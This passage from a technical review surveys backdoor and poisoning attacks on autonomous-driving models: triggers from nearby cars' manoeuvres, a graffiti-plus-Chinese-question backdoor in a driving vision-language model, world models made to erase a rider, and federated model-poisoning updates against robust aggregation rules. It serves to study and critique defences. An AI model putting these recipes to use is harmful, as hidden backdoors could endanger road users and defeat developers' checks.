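The type of test also matters more for these models. In an open-loop test, researchers run the model on recorded data and compare its output with the correct one. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next. Suppose a model steers the car 2 degrees too far to the left at 20 metres per second. In an open-loop test, the error stays at 2 degrees because the recording continues along the human driver's path. In a closed-loop test, the car drifts about 0.7 metres to the left every second and soon leaves its lane unless the model corrects the drift. Closed-loop tests need a simulator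 or a vehicle, and few studies of backdoors include them.

### Movements of nearby cars as a trigger

A sticker or a cone works as a trigger only if the camera sees it at a suitable size and in suitable light. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the movements of other cars instead. They describe an earlier attack that used one car's path to make a model mispredict future movements. Their own attack targets models that control the car directly.

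These models learn by offline reinforcement learning, from a fixed collection of recorded trips. Each step of a trip consists of a state, an action and a reward. The state is a list of 259 numbers, including the car's speed and heading, the direction of its route, and the distances to surrounding vehicles up to 50 metres away. The action sets the steering and throttle. The car earns reward for moving forward, loses 5 points for hitting a vehicle and loses 10 for leaving the road. Training looks for the policy $\pi$, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward:

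$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

In the poisoned trips, two cars carry out a chosen manoeuvre near the victim, and the attacker changes the victim's recorded action to a sudden left turn or sudden braking. For most of these models, the attacker must also falsify the reward. A car that turns off the road loses 10 points and makes no further progress, so a model that maximises reward would otherwise learn to avoid the turn however often it appeared in the data. The attacker therefore gives the poisoned steps a reward equal to half of the highest final reward.

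The researchers tried three triggers. In the first, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side. In the second, one car passes while another overtakes and moves in front. In the third, one car brakes suddenly ahead on the left while the other overtakes.

At first, the backdoor also responded to similar traffic. A model that had learned to turn left when two cars passed also turned left when only one passed, because the two situations look similar in the list of distances. Chen and colleagues solved this by adding near-miss examples, in which the manoeuvre resembles the trigger but the victim's recorded action is correct. To sort the examples, they described each trigger in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "this car enters this area between these two times". A program then scored each simulated manoeuvre by how well it met the description. Manoeuvres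 with positive scores were used as triggers, and those with scores far enough below zero were used as near misses.

Without these examples, similar but harmless manoeuvres kept the car from reaching its destination on 78% to 100% of trips, compared with 0% to 13% when the examples were included.

The closed-loop tests used the MetaDrive driving simulator, with three tasks of increasing difficulty and 100 trips for each result. The poisoning rate in the main experiments was 10%. The tables are inconsistent about which of the two harder tasks some results belong to, so ranges are safer than single figures. The following table gives the percentage of failed trips for five learning methods. The attacker's goal in the first three was the sudden left turn.

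| Learning method | Clean model | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21–42 | 33–45 | 31–90 |
| BCQ | 0–22 | 0–37 | 69–83 |
| COptiDICE | 0–23 | 0–33 | 100 |
| Behaviour cloning on safe trips | 23–44 | 35–48 | 71–92 |
| CDT | 10–34 | 15–34 | 65–73 |

Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. On one task, the backdoor disturbed the car's path but caused no additional failures, with the model failing on 31% of trips with the trigger and 35% without it. A version that trains only on safe trips was still vulnerable because the poisoned trips were short and had low recorded costs, so they passed the filter. CDT, a method designed for safety, was less affected than COptiDICE. The researchers suspect this is because CDT chooses actions partly at random.

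The attack was not always well hidden. On one task, the poisoned BCQ model failed on 37% of trips with no trigger present, while the clean model never failed, so an ordinary test would have shown that something was wrong.

More complicated triggers worked less reliably. With COptiDICE and the left turn, the car failed on every trip when two cars passed together, but on only 56% to 90% of trips when one braked and the other overtook. The trigger manoeuvre might have caused some failures by itself, and the tables do not show how a clean model responds to it. It probably did not cause many, because near misses are almost as demanding and had a low failure rate.

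One defence smooths the recorded actions by averaging each with its neighbours in time. When the attack aimed to cause sudden braking, smoothing cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but when it aimed to cause a left turn, every trip still failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing works poorly on the combination of steering and speed in a turn. Another possible reason is that even a weakened turn can take a car off the road, while weakened braking only slows it down. A second defence limits the size of each training gradient and adds random noise, so that no single example has much influence. It prevented no failures, probably because the poisoned trips did not produce unusually large gradients.

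The rarer the trigger is on real roads, the longer the backdoor stays hidden. In American traffic recordings from 2005 and 2006, two cars passed simultaneously in about 0.13% of passing manoeuvres, or one in 770. If other vehicles pass a car ten times a day, it would meet the trigger by chance about once every 77 days. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would meet it about 1,300 times a day, so a trigger that is rare for one driver would soon expose the backdoor in a large fleet. The researchers also tried to limit the backdoor to one passing speed, but it responded to speeds from 25 to 80 miles per hour.

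The attack also requires considerable access. Chen and colleagues imagine a dishonest annotation firm, but annotators usually label objects in recordings, while steering and throttle normally come from the car's own logs and a program calculates the rewards. The attacker also adds as many near-miss trips as poisoned ones, which raises the attacker's share of the data from a tenth to nearly a fifth. The simulator supplies clean distances instead of raw sensor data, so the experiment does not show whether a real car would perceive the manoeuvre accurately enough to respond.

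### Graffiti and a question in Chinese

A vision-language model takes images and a question as input and answers in words. In a car, it might explain what a pedestrian is likely to do or which manoeuvre is safe. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked two versions of DriveVLM, with 235 million and 769 million parameters. Both answer questions about pictures from six cameras around the car.

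The attack, called GLA, has a two-part trigger. An image generator adds graffiti to a wall in the camera image, and the question is translated from English into Chinese. The translation keeps the meaning, but the driving questions in the training data are mostly in English, so Chinese is unusual and the model can easily learn to recognise it. When both parts are present, the attacker wants the model to begin its answer with words the attacker has chosen.

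The researchers also trained models with only one part of the trigger. The table gives attack success rates in per cent at three poisoning rates.

| Trigger | Smaller model: 2.5% | 5% | 10% | Larger model: 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti only | 10 | 15 | 65 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chinese only | 60 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Both | 75 | 85 | 100 | 75 | 95 | 100 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the combined trigger of language and graffiti always worked. Nearly all of the effect came from the language. Graffiti alone did poorly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to training having left the image-processing part of the model unchanged. In the larger model, adding graffiti to the language trigger lowered the average success rate over the three poisoning rates from 95% to 90%, the figure given in the paper's summary.

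That difference may be due to chance. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, which would happen if the test had only 20 triggered questions. Each question would then change the rate by 5 points, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of about 86%.

The false-positive rate was at most 0.56% on clean inputs. Because the trigger has two parts, it also matters how the model responds to a Chinese question with no graffiti in view, which this rate does not measure. If Chinese alone is enough, anyone who speaks it to the car could activate the backdoor. The attacker also needs some way to influence the question, which may come from the car's own software rather than a passenger.

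Most of the usual quality scores, which compare the model's answers with prewritten reference answers, improved after poisoning. The table shows each score before the attack and its average across the three poisoning rates after the attack.

| Score | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 62.03 → 64.44 | 57.07 → 63.56 |
| BLEU-4 | 45.36 → 47.64 | 40.11 → 46.79 |
| METEOR | 34.49 → 35.15 | 34.34 → 34.70 |
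| ROUGE-L | 71.98 → 70.08 | 70.72 → 69.10 |
| CIDEr | 3.20 → 3.07 | 3.10 → 3.00 |

BLEU-2 and BLEU-3 also rose, so five of the seven scores improved and two fell. A developer who looked for a drop in BLEU would not have found one. Wang and colleagues argue that graffiti and translated questions make the training data more varied, which helps the model generalise. But three older attacks without these triggers also raised most of the BLEU scores, so the cause is at least as likely to be something all the poisoned models share, such as how the researchers fine-tuned them.

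BLEU is a weak test of safety because it counts shared words and phrases. Suppose the reference answer is "The car should brake for the pedestrian" and the model outputs "The car should not brake for the pedestrian". Seven of the output's eight words match the reference, which gives a BLEU-1 score of 87.5.

The experiment tested only question answering, not open-loop or closed-loop driving. Whether a false answer would endanger anyone depends on how the rest of the car uses it.

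### A rider who disappears from the predicted future

Some newer driving systems first predict how the scene will develop and then plan a path from that prediction. The predicting part, called a video world model, learns from ordinary recordings to predict the next frames from a few earlier ones. The actual next frames serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label the recordings.

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, planted a backdoor in such a model. They used VaViM, an open-source world model, and VaVAM, the action module that plans a path from VaViM's predictions. The attack proceeds as follows:

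1. The attacker takes a recording of eight frames. The model will observe the first four and learn to predict the last four.
2. The attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the four observed frames only. The rider's size and position change from frame to frame, as they would in real traffic.
3. The last four frames stay as they were, so they show the road without the rider.
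4. The developer fine-tunes the world model on a mixture of clean and poisoned recordings. On the poisoned ones, the loss is lowest when the model predicts that the rider will vanish.
5. The developer keeps the finished world model fixed and trains the action module on the paths of real drivers. The attacker changes none of these.
6. When such a rider approaches in a test, the world model predicts a clear road, and the action module plans to drive straight on.

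Like the attack on safety messages, this attack is clean-label only in the sense that the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. The inputs are still unrealistic, because a real rider does not vanish between two frames.

The correct paths in step 5 gave no protection because the action module never sees the camera image directly. It receives only the world model's internal representation of the future. Let $F$ be the world model, $G$ the action module, $x$ a scene with an empty road and $x'$ the same scene with the rider. The backdoor makes $F(x')$ nearly equal to $F(x)$, and therefore

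$$G(F(x')) \approx G(F(x)).$$

The action module has correctly learned to drive on when the road is empty. If a road with a rider had the same representation as an empty road, training on correct paths could not teach the module to treat the two differently. But a trace of the rider may remain, and the module might learn to use it if its training data included many such riders and the paths of drivers who avoided them. Sending current camera data to the action module through a second connection might also help, but Shuai and colleagues did not test any defences.

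The table gives the results in per cent for test cases in which the rider appears in all four observed frames. A case counts as a complete failure if the rider is missing from all four predicted frames and the planned action is unsafe.

| World model | Rider missing from prediction | Unsafe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2 | 83.8 | 70.0 |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |

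The clean model already failed completely in 12.5% of cases, and poisoning 5% of the data raised that rate by about 74 percentage points. When the poisoned model left the rider out of its prediction, the action it planned was unsafe about 93% of the time. The complete failure rate fell to 65% when the rider appeared in only some of the observed frames, so the model had evidently learned to respond to a rider who stays in view rather than to a single odd frame.

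These percentages come from a small test. Eight of the nine are consistent with a test set of 80 cases, and an appendix lists only 28 validation recordings for the 5% setting. The difference from the clean model is too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures could easily shift by several points.

A developer who compared the two models on ordinary tests would have picked the one with the backdoor. The error of its planned paths on clean data was 9% lower than the clean model's, and its generated images were closer to real ones by a standard measure. As with GLA, the poison probably did not cause the improvement, which could be due to differences between training runs.

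The trigger was less specific than an attacker would want. A rider in blue caused complete failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, compared with 12.5% for the clean model. Unlike a sticker, the trigger is a person the car must avoid. Delivery riders in yellow are common in some cities, so the car could endanger them without any further action by the attacker. But a developer who tested the car on those streets would also have a good chance of finding the problem.

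Poisoned recordings of this kind should also be easier to find than most. Without knowing the trigger, a developer could run an ordinary object detector over the training videos and look for road users who vanish in the middle of the picture with nothing blocking the view.

Shuai and colleagues tested the system in an open loop and did not measure collisions. They counted an action as unsafe if the planned path continued forward when the car should have slowed down or stopped. On a real road, the car would make new predictions continually as the rider came closer. It might erase the rider each time, or recognise them at close range, where the image differs more from the poisoned examples. Only a closed-loop test could show which would happen. The riders were also inserted digitally, so it is not known how well a real person in yellow would activate the backdoor.

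### A backdoor in one version of an adjustable model

Some developers want a car to switch between fast and accurate models as conditions change. Storing many separate networks would take a lot of memory, so they train a supernet, a large network containing up to $10^{19}$ smaller subnetworks that share parameters. The car could use a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly in a storm, and a smaller one that responds sooner when driving faster on a clear day.

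Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, hid a backdoor in one chosen subnetwork. The trigger works only when the car is using that subnetwork, so an attacker could in principle tie the backdoor to a type of weather or a range of speeds. The researchers presented the work at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in October 2025, and the conference's evaluators awarded its code a badge for reproducible results (Oygenblik, 2025, *VillainNet Presented at CCS25*).

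Ordinary poisoning cannot achieve this because the subnetworks share parameters. When the researchers trained a supernet for traffic signs on images with a coloured square as the trigger, the attack success rate was close to 100% in practically every subnetwork. Training only the chosen subnetwork on the poisoned images still left many others with a rate above 50%. VillainNet changes the training procedure so that the chosen subnetwork learns the attacker's label for triggered images while the others learn the correct label for the same images, with more weight on the subnetworks that differ most from the chosen one. These corrections serve the same purpose as the near-miss examples in the attack on reinforcement-learning drivers. The attacker therefore needs control of the training program, as a supplier of pretrained models or an insider would have, not just access to the data.

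The researchers report a success rate of about 99%, similar to traditional attacks. On traffic signs, it averaged 94% over twelve combinations of network and chosen subnetwork, ranging from 75.0% to 99.6%. In the other subnetworks they checked, the success rate was below 7% except in one case, where it reached 17%. Clean accuracy remained around 95%.

Of 1,000 subnetworks sampled from each of twelve poisoned supernets, an average of 33 showed signs of the backdoor. A defender who tested subnetworks at random would need an average of 66 tests to find one of these, and 250 for the best-hidden attack. After ordinary poisoning, a single test would be enough. A few well-hidden attacks raise the average of 66 considerably, since half of the twelve required fewer than 30 tests.

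These are averages, so a defender who wants to be reasonably sure of finding the backdoor needs more tests. If a share $q$ of the subnetworks reveals the backdoor, the chance of finding at least one of them in $n$ tests is $1-(1-q)^n$. For the best-hidden attack, with $q = 0.004$, a 95% chance requires about 750 tests.

Even this may be too optimistic, because Oygenblik and colleagues knew the trigger and could therefore measure each subnetwork's attack success rate. They counted a subnetwork as revealing if its rate was clearly higher than normal. In one supernet, 66 of the 1,000 subnetworks met this standard, although none had a success rate above 8.5%. A defender who does not know the trigger would have great difficulty noticing such a weak response.

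However, a defender can test the subnetworks that the car will use instead of searching at random. A car is unlikely to use more than a small selection of the $10^{19}$ subnetworks, and the developer who wrote the rule for switching between them knows which ones. If there are ten, ten tests cover them all. This would remove much of the attack's advantage, because a backdoor in a subnetwork that the car never uses is harmless.

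The experiments used still images of traffic signs and everyday objects, with no vehicle or closed-loop testing. The connection to storms and driving speed illustrates how an attacker might use the method. The researchers acknowledge that targeting real driving conditions would require detailed knowledge of the car's software.

### Models of traffic as a network

Graph neural networks represent traffic as points and connections, such as vehicles and the roads or radio links between them. Each point repeatedly combines its data with its neighbours' data, which makes these networks useful for predicting congestion or the paths of several vehicles at once. For the same reason, a backdoor trigger can be a pattern spread over several vehicles.

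In *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical traffic-light system that has learned to treat regular pulses of fake traffic as a sign of an empty road. When an attacker reproduces the pulses with false radio messages, the system shortens the green phase and a queue builds up. The mechanism is plausible because it combines an ordinary backdoor with false vehicle messages, which researchers have studied for years. But the example has no measured success rate, so it is much weaker evidence than the simulated crashes caused by two passing cars.

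## Model poisoning in shared vehicle models

In model poisoning, malicious clients send false model updates to the server, whereas most of the attacks described so far tamper with training data. The harm depends largely on how the server combines the false updates with those from honest clients.

### One update against nine

In an example with one parameter and ten equally weighted clients, nine honest clients send the updates 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.9, which average 1. If the tenth client sends −11, the mean is (9 − 11)/10 = −0.2. The parameter moves the wrong way, although nine of the ten updates were positive.

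The attacker could have produced any other mean just as easily. If the honest updates add up to $H$, an update of $nm - H$ gives $n$ clients a mean of exactly $m$. For a mean of −5, the attacker would send −59. With more honest clients, the attacker has to send a larger update, but plain averaging accepts updates of any size. Plain averaging also takes very little computation, and Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr noted in *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) that it was the only rule that federated applications used in practice.

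### How attackers choose their updates

Honest training lowers the loss, so an update with the opposite sign raises it. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) refines this idea by having malicious clients train on correctly labelled data to increase the loss, then rescale the resulting update to the average length of an honest one so that its size does not reveal the attack.

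Other attackers rely on size. Suppose an attacker has prepared a model $w'$, for instance one with a backdoor, and wants the server to adopt it. The malicious client multiplies the difference between $w'$ and the current model by the number of clients, and the averaging then cancels the factor:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(n\,(w' - w^t) + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big) = w' + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k$$

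Here $\Delta_k$ is the update of honest client $k$. Late in training these updates are small, so the new global model is nearly the same as the attacker's model. One client can therefore plant a backdoor in a single round, but its update is easy to notice because it is many times larger than the others.

A more cautious attacker stays within the spread of the honest updates. The "a little is enough" (LIE) attack takes the average honest update and shifts each parameter by a small multiple of its standard deviation. MinMax allows a larger change, as long as the false update is no farther from any honest one than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. FLStealth, a 2024 attack on models that predict vehicles' paths, also disguises its updates as honest ones.

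Small shifts add up because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. Suppose an attacker lowers a parameter by $b$ in every round, while honest training closes a fraction $k$ of the gap to the correct value. The two effects balance when the gap is $b/k$. With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 0.1$, the parameter settles 1.0 below its correct value, ten times the shift of a single round.

### Robust aggregation rules

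Four kinds of rule recur in the experiments on vehicles:

- The coordinate median takes the middle value of the clients' updates, separately for each parameter.
- The trimmed mean removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum compares whole updates. For each one, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - m - 2$ nearest others, where $m$ is the number of malicious clients the server expects. It then adopts the single update with the lowest total.
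- Server-reference rules such as FLTrust need a small trusted dataset. The server trains on it, gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own, and ignores those that point the opposite way.

The table applies the first three to the example, with $m = 1$ and one value trimmed from each end.

| Rule | Tenth client honest (+1) | Tenth client sends −11 | Tenth client sends +0.3 |
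|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.93 |
| Coordinate median | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

All three rules remove most of the effect of the −11 update. Its Krum score is about 976, compared with 1.33 for the honest update of 0.8.

The update of +0.3 lies between two honest ones, so none of the rules singles it out. It lowers the result a little under every rule, but it does more harm under the robust rules than under the plain mean, because the median and the trimmed mean discard the highest honest values, which would have offset it, and Krum bases the whole round on one client's update. FLTrust would not reject it either if the server's own update was positive.

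The trimmed mean and Krum also depend on a good estimate of $m$. If two of eleven clients are malicious and send −11, but the server trims only one value from each end, the trimmed mean is −0.43, while the median remains 0.8.

Krum has a further weakness in large models because it compares updates only by their total distance. Suppose honest updates vary independently with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ parameters, so that two of them lie about $s\sqrt{2d}$ apart. An attacker can copy the average honest update and change a single parameter by $s\sqrt{d}$ without exceeding that distance. For ResNet-18, which has eleven million parameters, that change is about 3,300 standard deviations. The median and the trimmed mean would filter it out because they are computed separately for each parameter.

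Norm bounding is simpler than any of these rules. The server shortens every update that exceeds a length limit to that limit, then takes the plain mean. With a limit of 2, the −11 in the example becomes −2 and the mean is 0.7.

Robust aggregation can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues trained an image classifier on uneven data from 1,000 clients. Its accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging, the trimmed mean or norm bounding, 84.2% with the median and 46.9% with Krum. Krum did poorly because it uses only one client's update, and one client's images rarely represent everyone's. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, reached 86.2%.

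### Traffic lights with twenty clients

Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, compared 14 aggregation rules on pictures of red, yellow and green traffic lights, with five malicious clients out of 20. Plain averaging was 99.7% accurate without an attack and about 98% or more accurate under six of the seven attacks. The seventh attack, which enlarged the malicious updates, reduced its accuracy to 51.3%. Under the same attack, accuracy stayed above 98% with the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust.

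Several of the other attacks target particular robust rules, which may explain why they barely affected the plain mean. The attack designed for Krum did lower Krum's accuracy to 84.3%.

The clients that sent enlarged updates had also trained on images with a trigger. Mia and Amini report only overall accuracy, not the attack success rate, so it is unknown whether the robust rules blocked the backdoor.

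### Emergency braking in simulation

Model poisoning did far more damage in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's scenario, five cars drive in a line on a motorway and the first one brakes to a halt. A learned policy controls the middle three. Its eight inputs describe the gaps between the cars, their speeds and their accelerations. It sets an acceleration between 3 and −12 metres per second squared, though few ordinary cars can brake that hard. The policy receives a reward for avoiding a collision and a large penalty for causing one.

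Ten clients train the policy and send their gradients to a roadside server as updates. Two clients are malicious, and the attacker is assumed to know everything, including the aggregation rule and the other clients' gradients. The researchers measured the no-collision rate over more than 50,000 scenarios, excluding those where a crash was unavoidable.

Without an attack, the shared policy avoided every collision under all the rules. A policy that one client trained alone avoided 89% of collisions. The table gives the no-collision rate under attack as a percentage.

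| Attack | What the malicious clients send | Plain mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Very large random numbers | 14 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| History | Enlarged copies of earlier updates | 8 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 100 |
| MPAF | A greatly enlarged pull towards a chosen point | 11 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 9 |
| FTI | A similar pull, reweighted to avoid detection | 12 | 14 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
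| Trim | Updates designed to defeat the median and trimmed mean | 15 | 7 | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Krum attack | Updates designed to defeat Krum | 29 | 24 | 13 | 23 | 100 |
| MinMax | Updates within the largest honest distance | 13 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| MinSum | The same idea, applied to the sum of distances | 10 | 14 | 100 | 9 | 8 |
| LIE | A small shift in every parameter | 11 | 10 | 23 | 27 | 100 |
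| Adaptive | Updates designed with full knowledge of the rule | 14 | 11 | 7 | 14 | 14 |

FTI reduced the rate to between 8% and 14% under all five rules. The trimmed mean fully withstood MinSum, which defeated the other four rules. No rule in the table withstood all ten attacks. The median failed against six and Krum against seven. Medam proposes these two rules for protecting a fleet's shared detector of false messages, but reports no experiments.

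Hardly any result lies between 30% and 100%, probably because every scenario requires the same response. A policy that has learned to brake passes nearly all of them, and one that keeps accelerating fails nearly all. The figures show whether an attack succeeded, but not how serious a milder attack would be. Some are also hard to explain. MPAF's enlarged updates should be among the easiest for Krum to reject, yet Krum failed against them. The tables do not report variation between training runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

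The server could easily catch a policy this bad by running each new version through the same simulation before release. A no-collision rate of 10% is far below the 99.95% that Zhang and colleagues cite as the minimum for deployment. If operators test before release, these untargeted attacks are more likely to waste training than to cause crashes.

### The SecApp defence

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, SecApp, combines a filter on the server with training in digital twins, which are simulations built from measurements of a real system and kept up to date with new ones. SecApp's twin reproduces a stretch of the I-695 motorway in Baltimore from drone recordings. The researchers vary the noise, the starting positions and the other cars' manoeuvres so that clients can train on rare emergencies without danger.

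In each round, the filter works as follows:

1. It keeps a gradient $g_k$ only if more than half of all the gradients lie within a distance $\psi$ of it.
2. From those it has kept, it picks the one closest to their mean as the centre, $c$.
3. It returns to the gradients of all the clients and accepts every one that satisfies $\lVert g_k - a \rVert \le \lambda \lVert c - a \rVert$, where $a$ is the result of the previous round.
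4. It averages the accepted gradients.

The published settings are $\psi = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$. With these settings, step 1 removes −11 from the ten numbers above, along with the honest 1.9, which has too few neighbours. The centre is 0.8. If the previous result was 1.2, the centre is 0.4 away from it, and step 3 accepts everything within a distance of 4. This restores 1.9 but not −11, and the result is 1.0. An update of −2.5 would also pass step 3 after being excluded in step 1, and would lower the result to 0.65. The filter is therefore most lenient when the honest gradients have changed a lot since the previous round.

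With SecApp, the no-collision rate was 100% under all ten attacks and in tests with up to 40% malicious clients. The filter wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of honest gradients and let through at most 2% of malicious ones. The 2% figure comes from the random attack, which is odd because that attack's updates have a typical value of about 100 for each of roughly 130,000 parameters and should be the easiest to exclude.

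Both settings need careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1,000, and only $\lambda = 10$ withstood every attack. Of the four values of $\psi$ they tried, only $\psi = 1$ did. At $\psi = 0.1$, the policy caused collisions in 18% of scenarios even without an attack. An operator would have to find good values without knowing which attack to expect, and the right $\psi$ depends on the size of the gradients, which differs from model to model. The researchers also tested a version that adjusts $\lambda$ automatically, and it withstood the two attacks they tried on it.

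They prove that training with SecApp converges if fewer than half the clients are malicious. The proof assumes that all honest clients sample from one common environment, so it does not cover uneven data. It also requires $\lambda$ to be at most $(\psi - \lVert c - a \rVert)/\lVert c - a \rVert$. The published settings meet this limit only when the centre is within about 0.09 of the previous result, and they do not report how often this was the case. Even then, convergence means that the policy stops improving at a point where the gradient is small, which does not guarantee that it avoids collisions.

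SecApp needs a central server. Zhang and colleagues' driving tests cover only braking and accelerating in a line of cars. They also tested SecApp on a system that stores popular content at mobile-phone base stations, where it withstood all eight attacks they tried.

### How many malicious clients are realistic?

In these experiments, a fifth or a quarter of the clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argue that such proportions are unrealistic. Google's phone keyboard, for example, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million hacked phones. An attacker would have to buy or break into the devices, escape detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Anyone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud. The researchers consider 0.01% of clients a realistic upper limit for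 model poisoning, and 0.1% for data poisoning, which requires less access.

Within these limits, untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. This held in most settings even with 1% malicious clients. Norm bounding protected the model as well as the rules that require more computation. One reason the attacks had little effect is that the server selects only a small share of the clients in each round, so most rounds include no malicious client.

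The researchers also concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured accuracy under attack as the highest value the model reached in any round. In the main experiment, on handwritten characters, the server selected 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, there is about a 92% chance that the server selects at least one of them over the 500 rounds. According to the paper, one such client is enough to prevent all further learning under plain averaging. The measure would then record the model's accuracy before learning stopped, which is reasonable only if the server keeps old versions and can recognise the best one. The paper is also inconsistent about how much model poisoning lowered accuracy in this experiment, giving ten points in the introduction and about two in the results section.

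The study covers only untargeted attacks, so it does not show that backdoors are equally harmless at these numbers. It also assumes that the operator keeps fake clients out. Mozaffari and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2024, because many federated systems run on less secure platforms, where an attacker can invent clients instead of hacking real ones. Fake clients have no real data, which makes their updates less effective. The researchers therefore had the attacker hack a few real clients and train an image generator on their data to produce data for the fake ones.

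The table shows the accuracy of a ten-class image classifier when a fifth of clients were malicious and the server used the median. The costs assume that a hacked device costs one dollar and that one in a hundred hacked devices has the right application.

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 249 fake, 1 hacked | $250 | 13.3% |
| 247 fake, 3 hacked | $300 | 11.7% |
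| 244 fake, 5 hacked | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 hacked | $20,000 | 10.6% |

The attacker did almost as much damage with one hacked client and 249 fake ones as with 200 hacked clients, at little more than 1% of the cost. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 10%.

*BadSampler* (2024) presents a data-poisoning attack designed to work within the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues had proposed. But *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) finds that some studies still assume too many malicious clients, or a fixed number in every round, and argues that selecting clients at random would greatly reduce the harm.

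Attackers need less knowledge than has been assumed. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested malicious clients that share a goal but never communicate, have no access to other clients' updates and do not know which defence the server uses. Their attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks.

### From phones to cars

For a very large fleet with one central server, the objection is convincing. If 100 cars in a million are malicious and the server selects 1,000 cars at random each round, only about one round in ten includes a malicious one. With norm bounding, a single car has very little influence.

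Many proposed vehicle systems are much smaller. A roadside server may combine updates from the ten nearest cars, and an attacker who parks two malicious cars among them controls 20% of the clients, as in the braking experiment. Random selection gives no protection if location decides which cars take part. Training without a server has the same problem, since a car that averages its model with those of three neighbours gives each a quarter of the weight.

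Certificates make fake clients more expensive, because each fake car needs credentials from an authority. The prices in the table above therefore don't apply to a fleet that checks credentials. However, Medam notes that attackers may clone valid credentials or use stolen ones before news of their cancellation spreads. And unless the authority helps the server link each car's short-lived pseudonyms, one car could pose as several clients.

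The server can also try to identify fake clients by their behaviour. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) describes FoolsGold, a rule that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another over many rounds. Fake clients with a common goal tend to send similar updates, but honest cars on the same roads may do so too. In Mia and Amini's traffic-light test, FoolsGold reached only 51.2% accuracy without any attack.

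Cars of one model line run the same software, so a single flaw could let an attacker take control of all of them at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limits on the cost of hacking each device separately, which would then hardly matter. They discuss a similar case, an insider at the app's developer, and argue that such a person would probably control the server as well. That may be true of a manufacturer's employee, but not of an outsider who finds a flaw in the cars.

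A shared fault could have the same effect without an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a server cannot tell an untargeted attack from a malfunction by looking at the updates. Suppose a faulty camera driver makes six cars out of ten send −1 while the other four send +1. The plain mean is −0.2, but the median is −1 because the faulty cars are the majority. Krum would also choose a faulty update, and SecApp's first filter would keep only faulty ones. A server with trusted test data could detect that the model had become worse, and comparing updates by software version would help find the cause.

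## Searching training data and finished models for poison

Filters on updates work only during training. Afterwards, a developer can examine the training examples, the finished model or both. Label flipping leaves images that do not match their labels. A backdoor planted through data leaves triggered examples in the dataset and a response to the trigger in the model's parameters. If a supplier delivers a model with a backdoor, the customer can examine only the parameters. Model poisoning does not require false examples, and the server averages the false updates with the others, so they are lost unless it keeps copies.

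### Checking the labels

The simplest checks compare an example's label with those of similar examples. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe a 2018 defence against label flipping that gives every example the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, tested a newer version on driving images. They cut out the contents of each bounding box and used a pretrained network to turn the cutout into a list of features. They then compared each object's label with those of the ten objects whose features were most similar. If $n_c$ neighbours have the label $c$ and the object's own label is $y$, its score is

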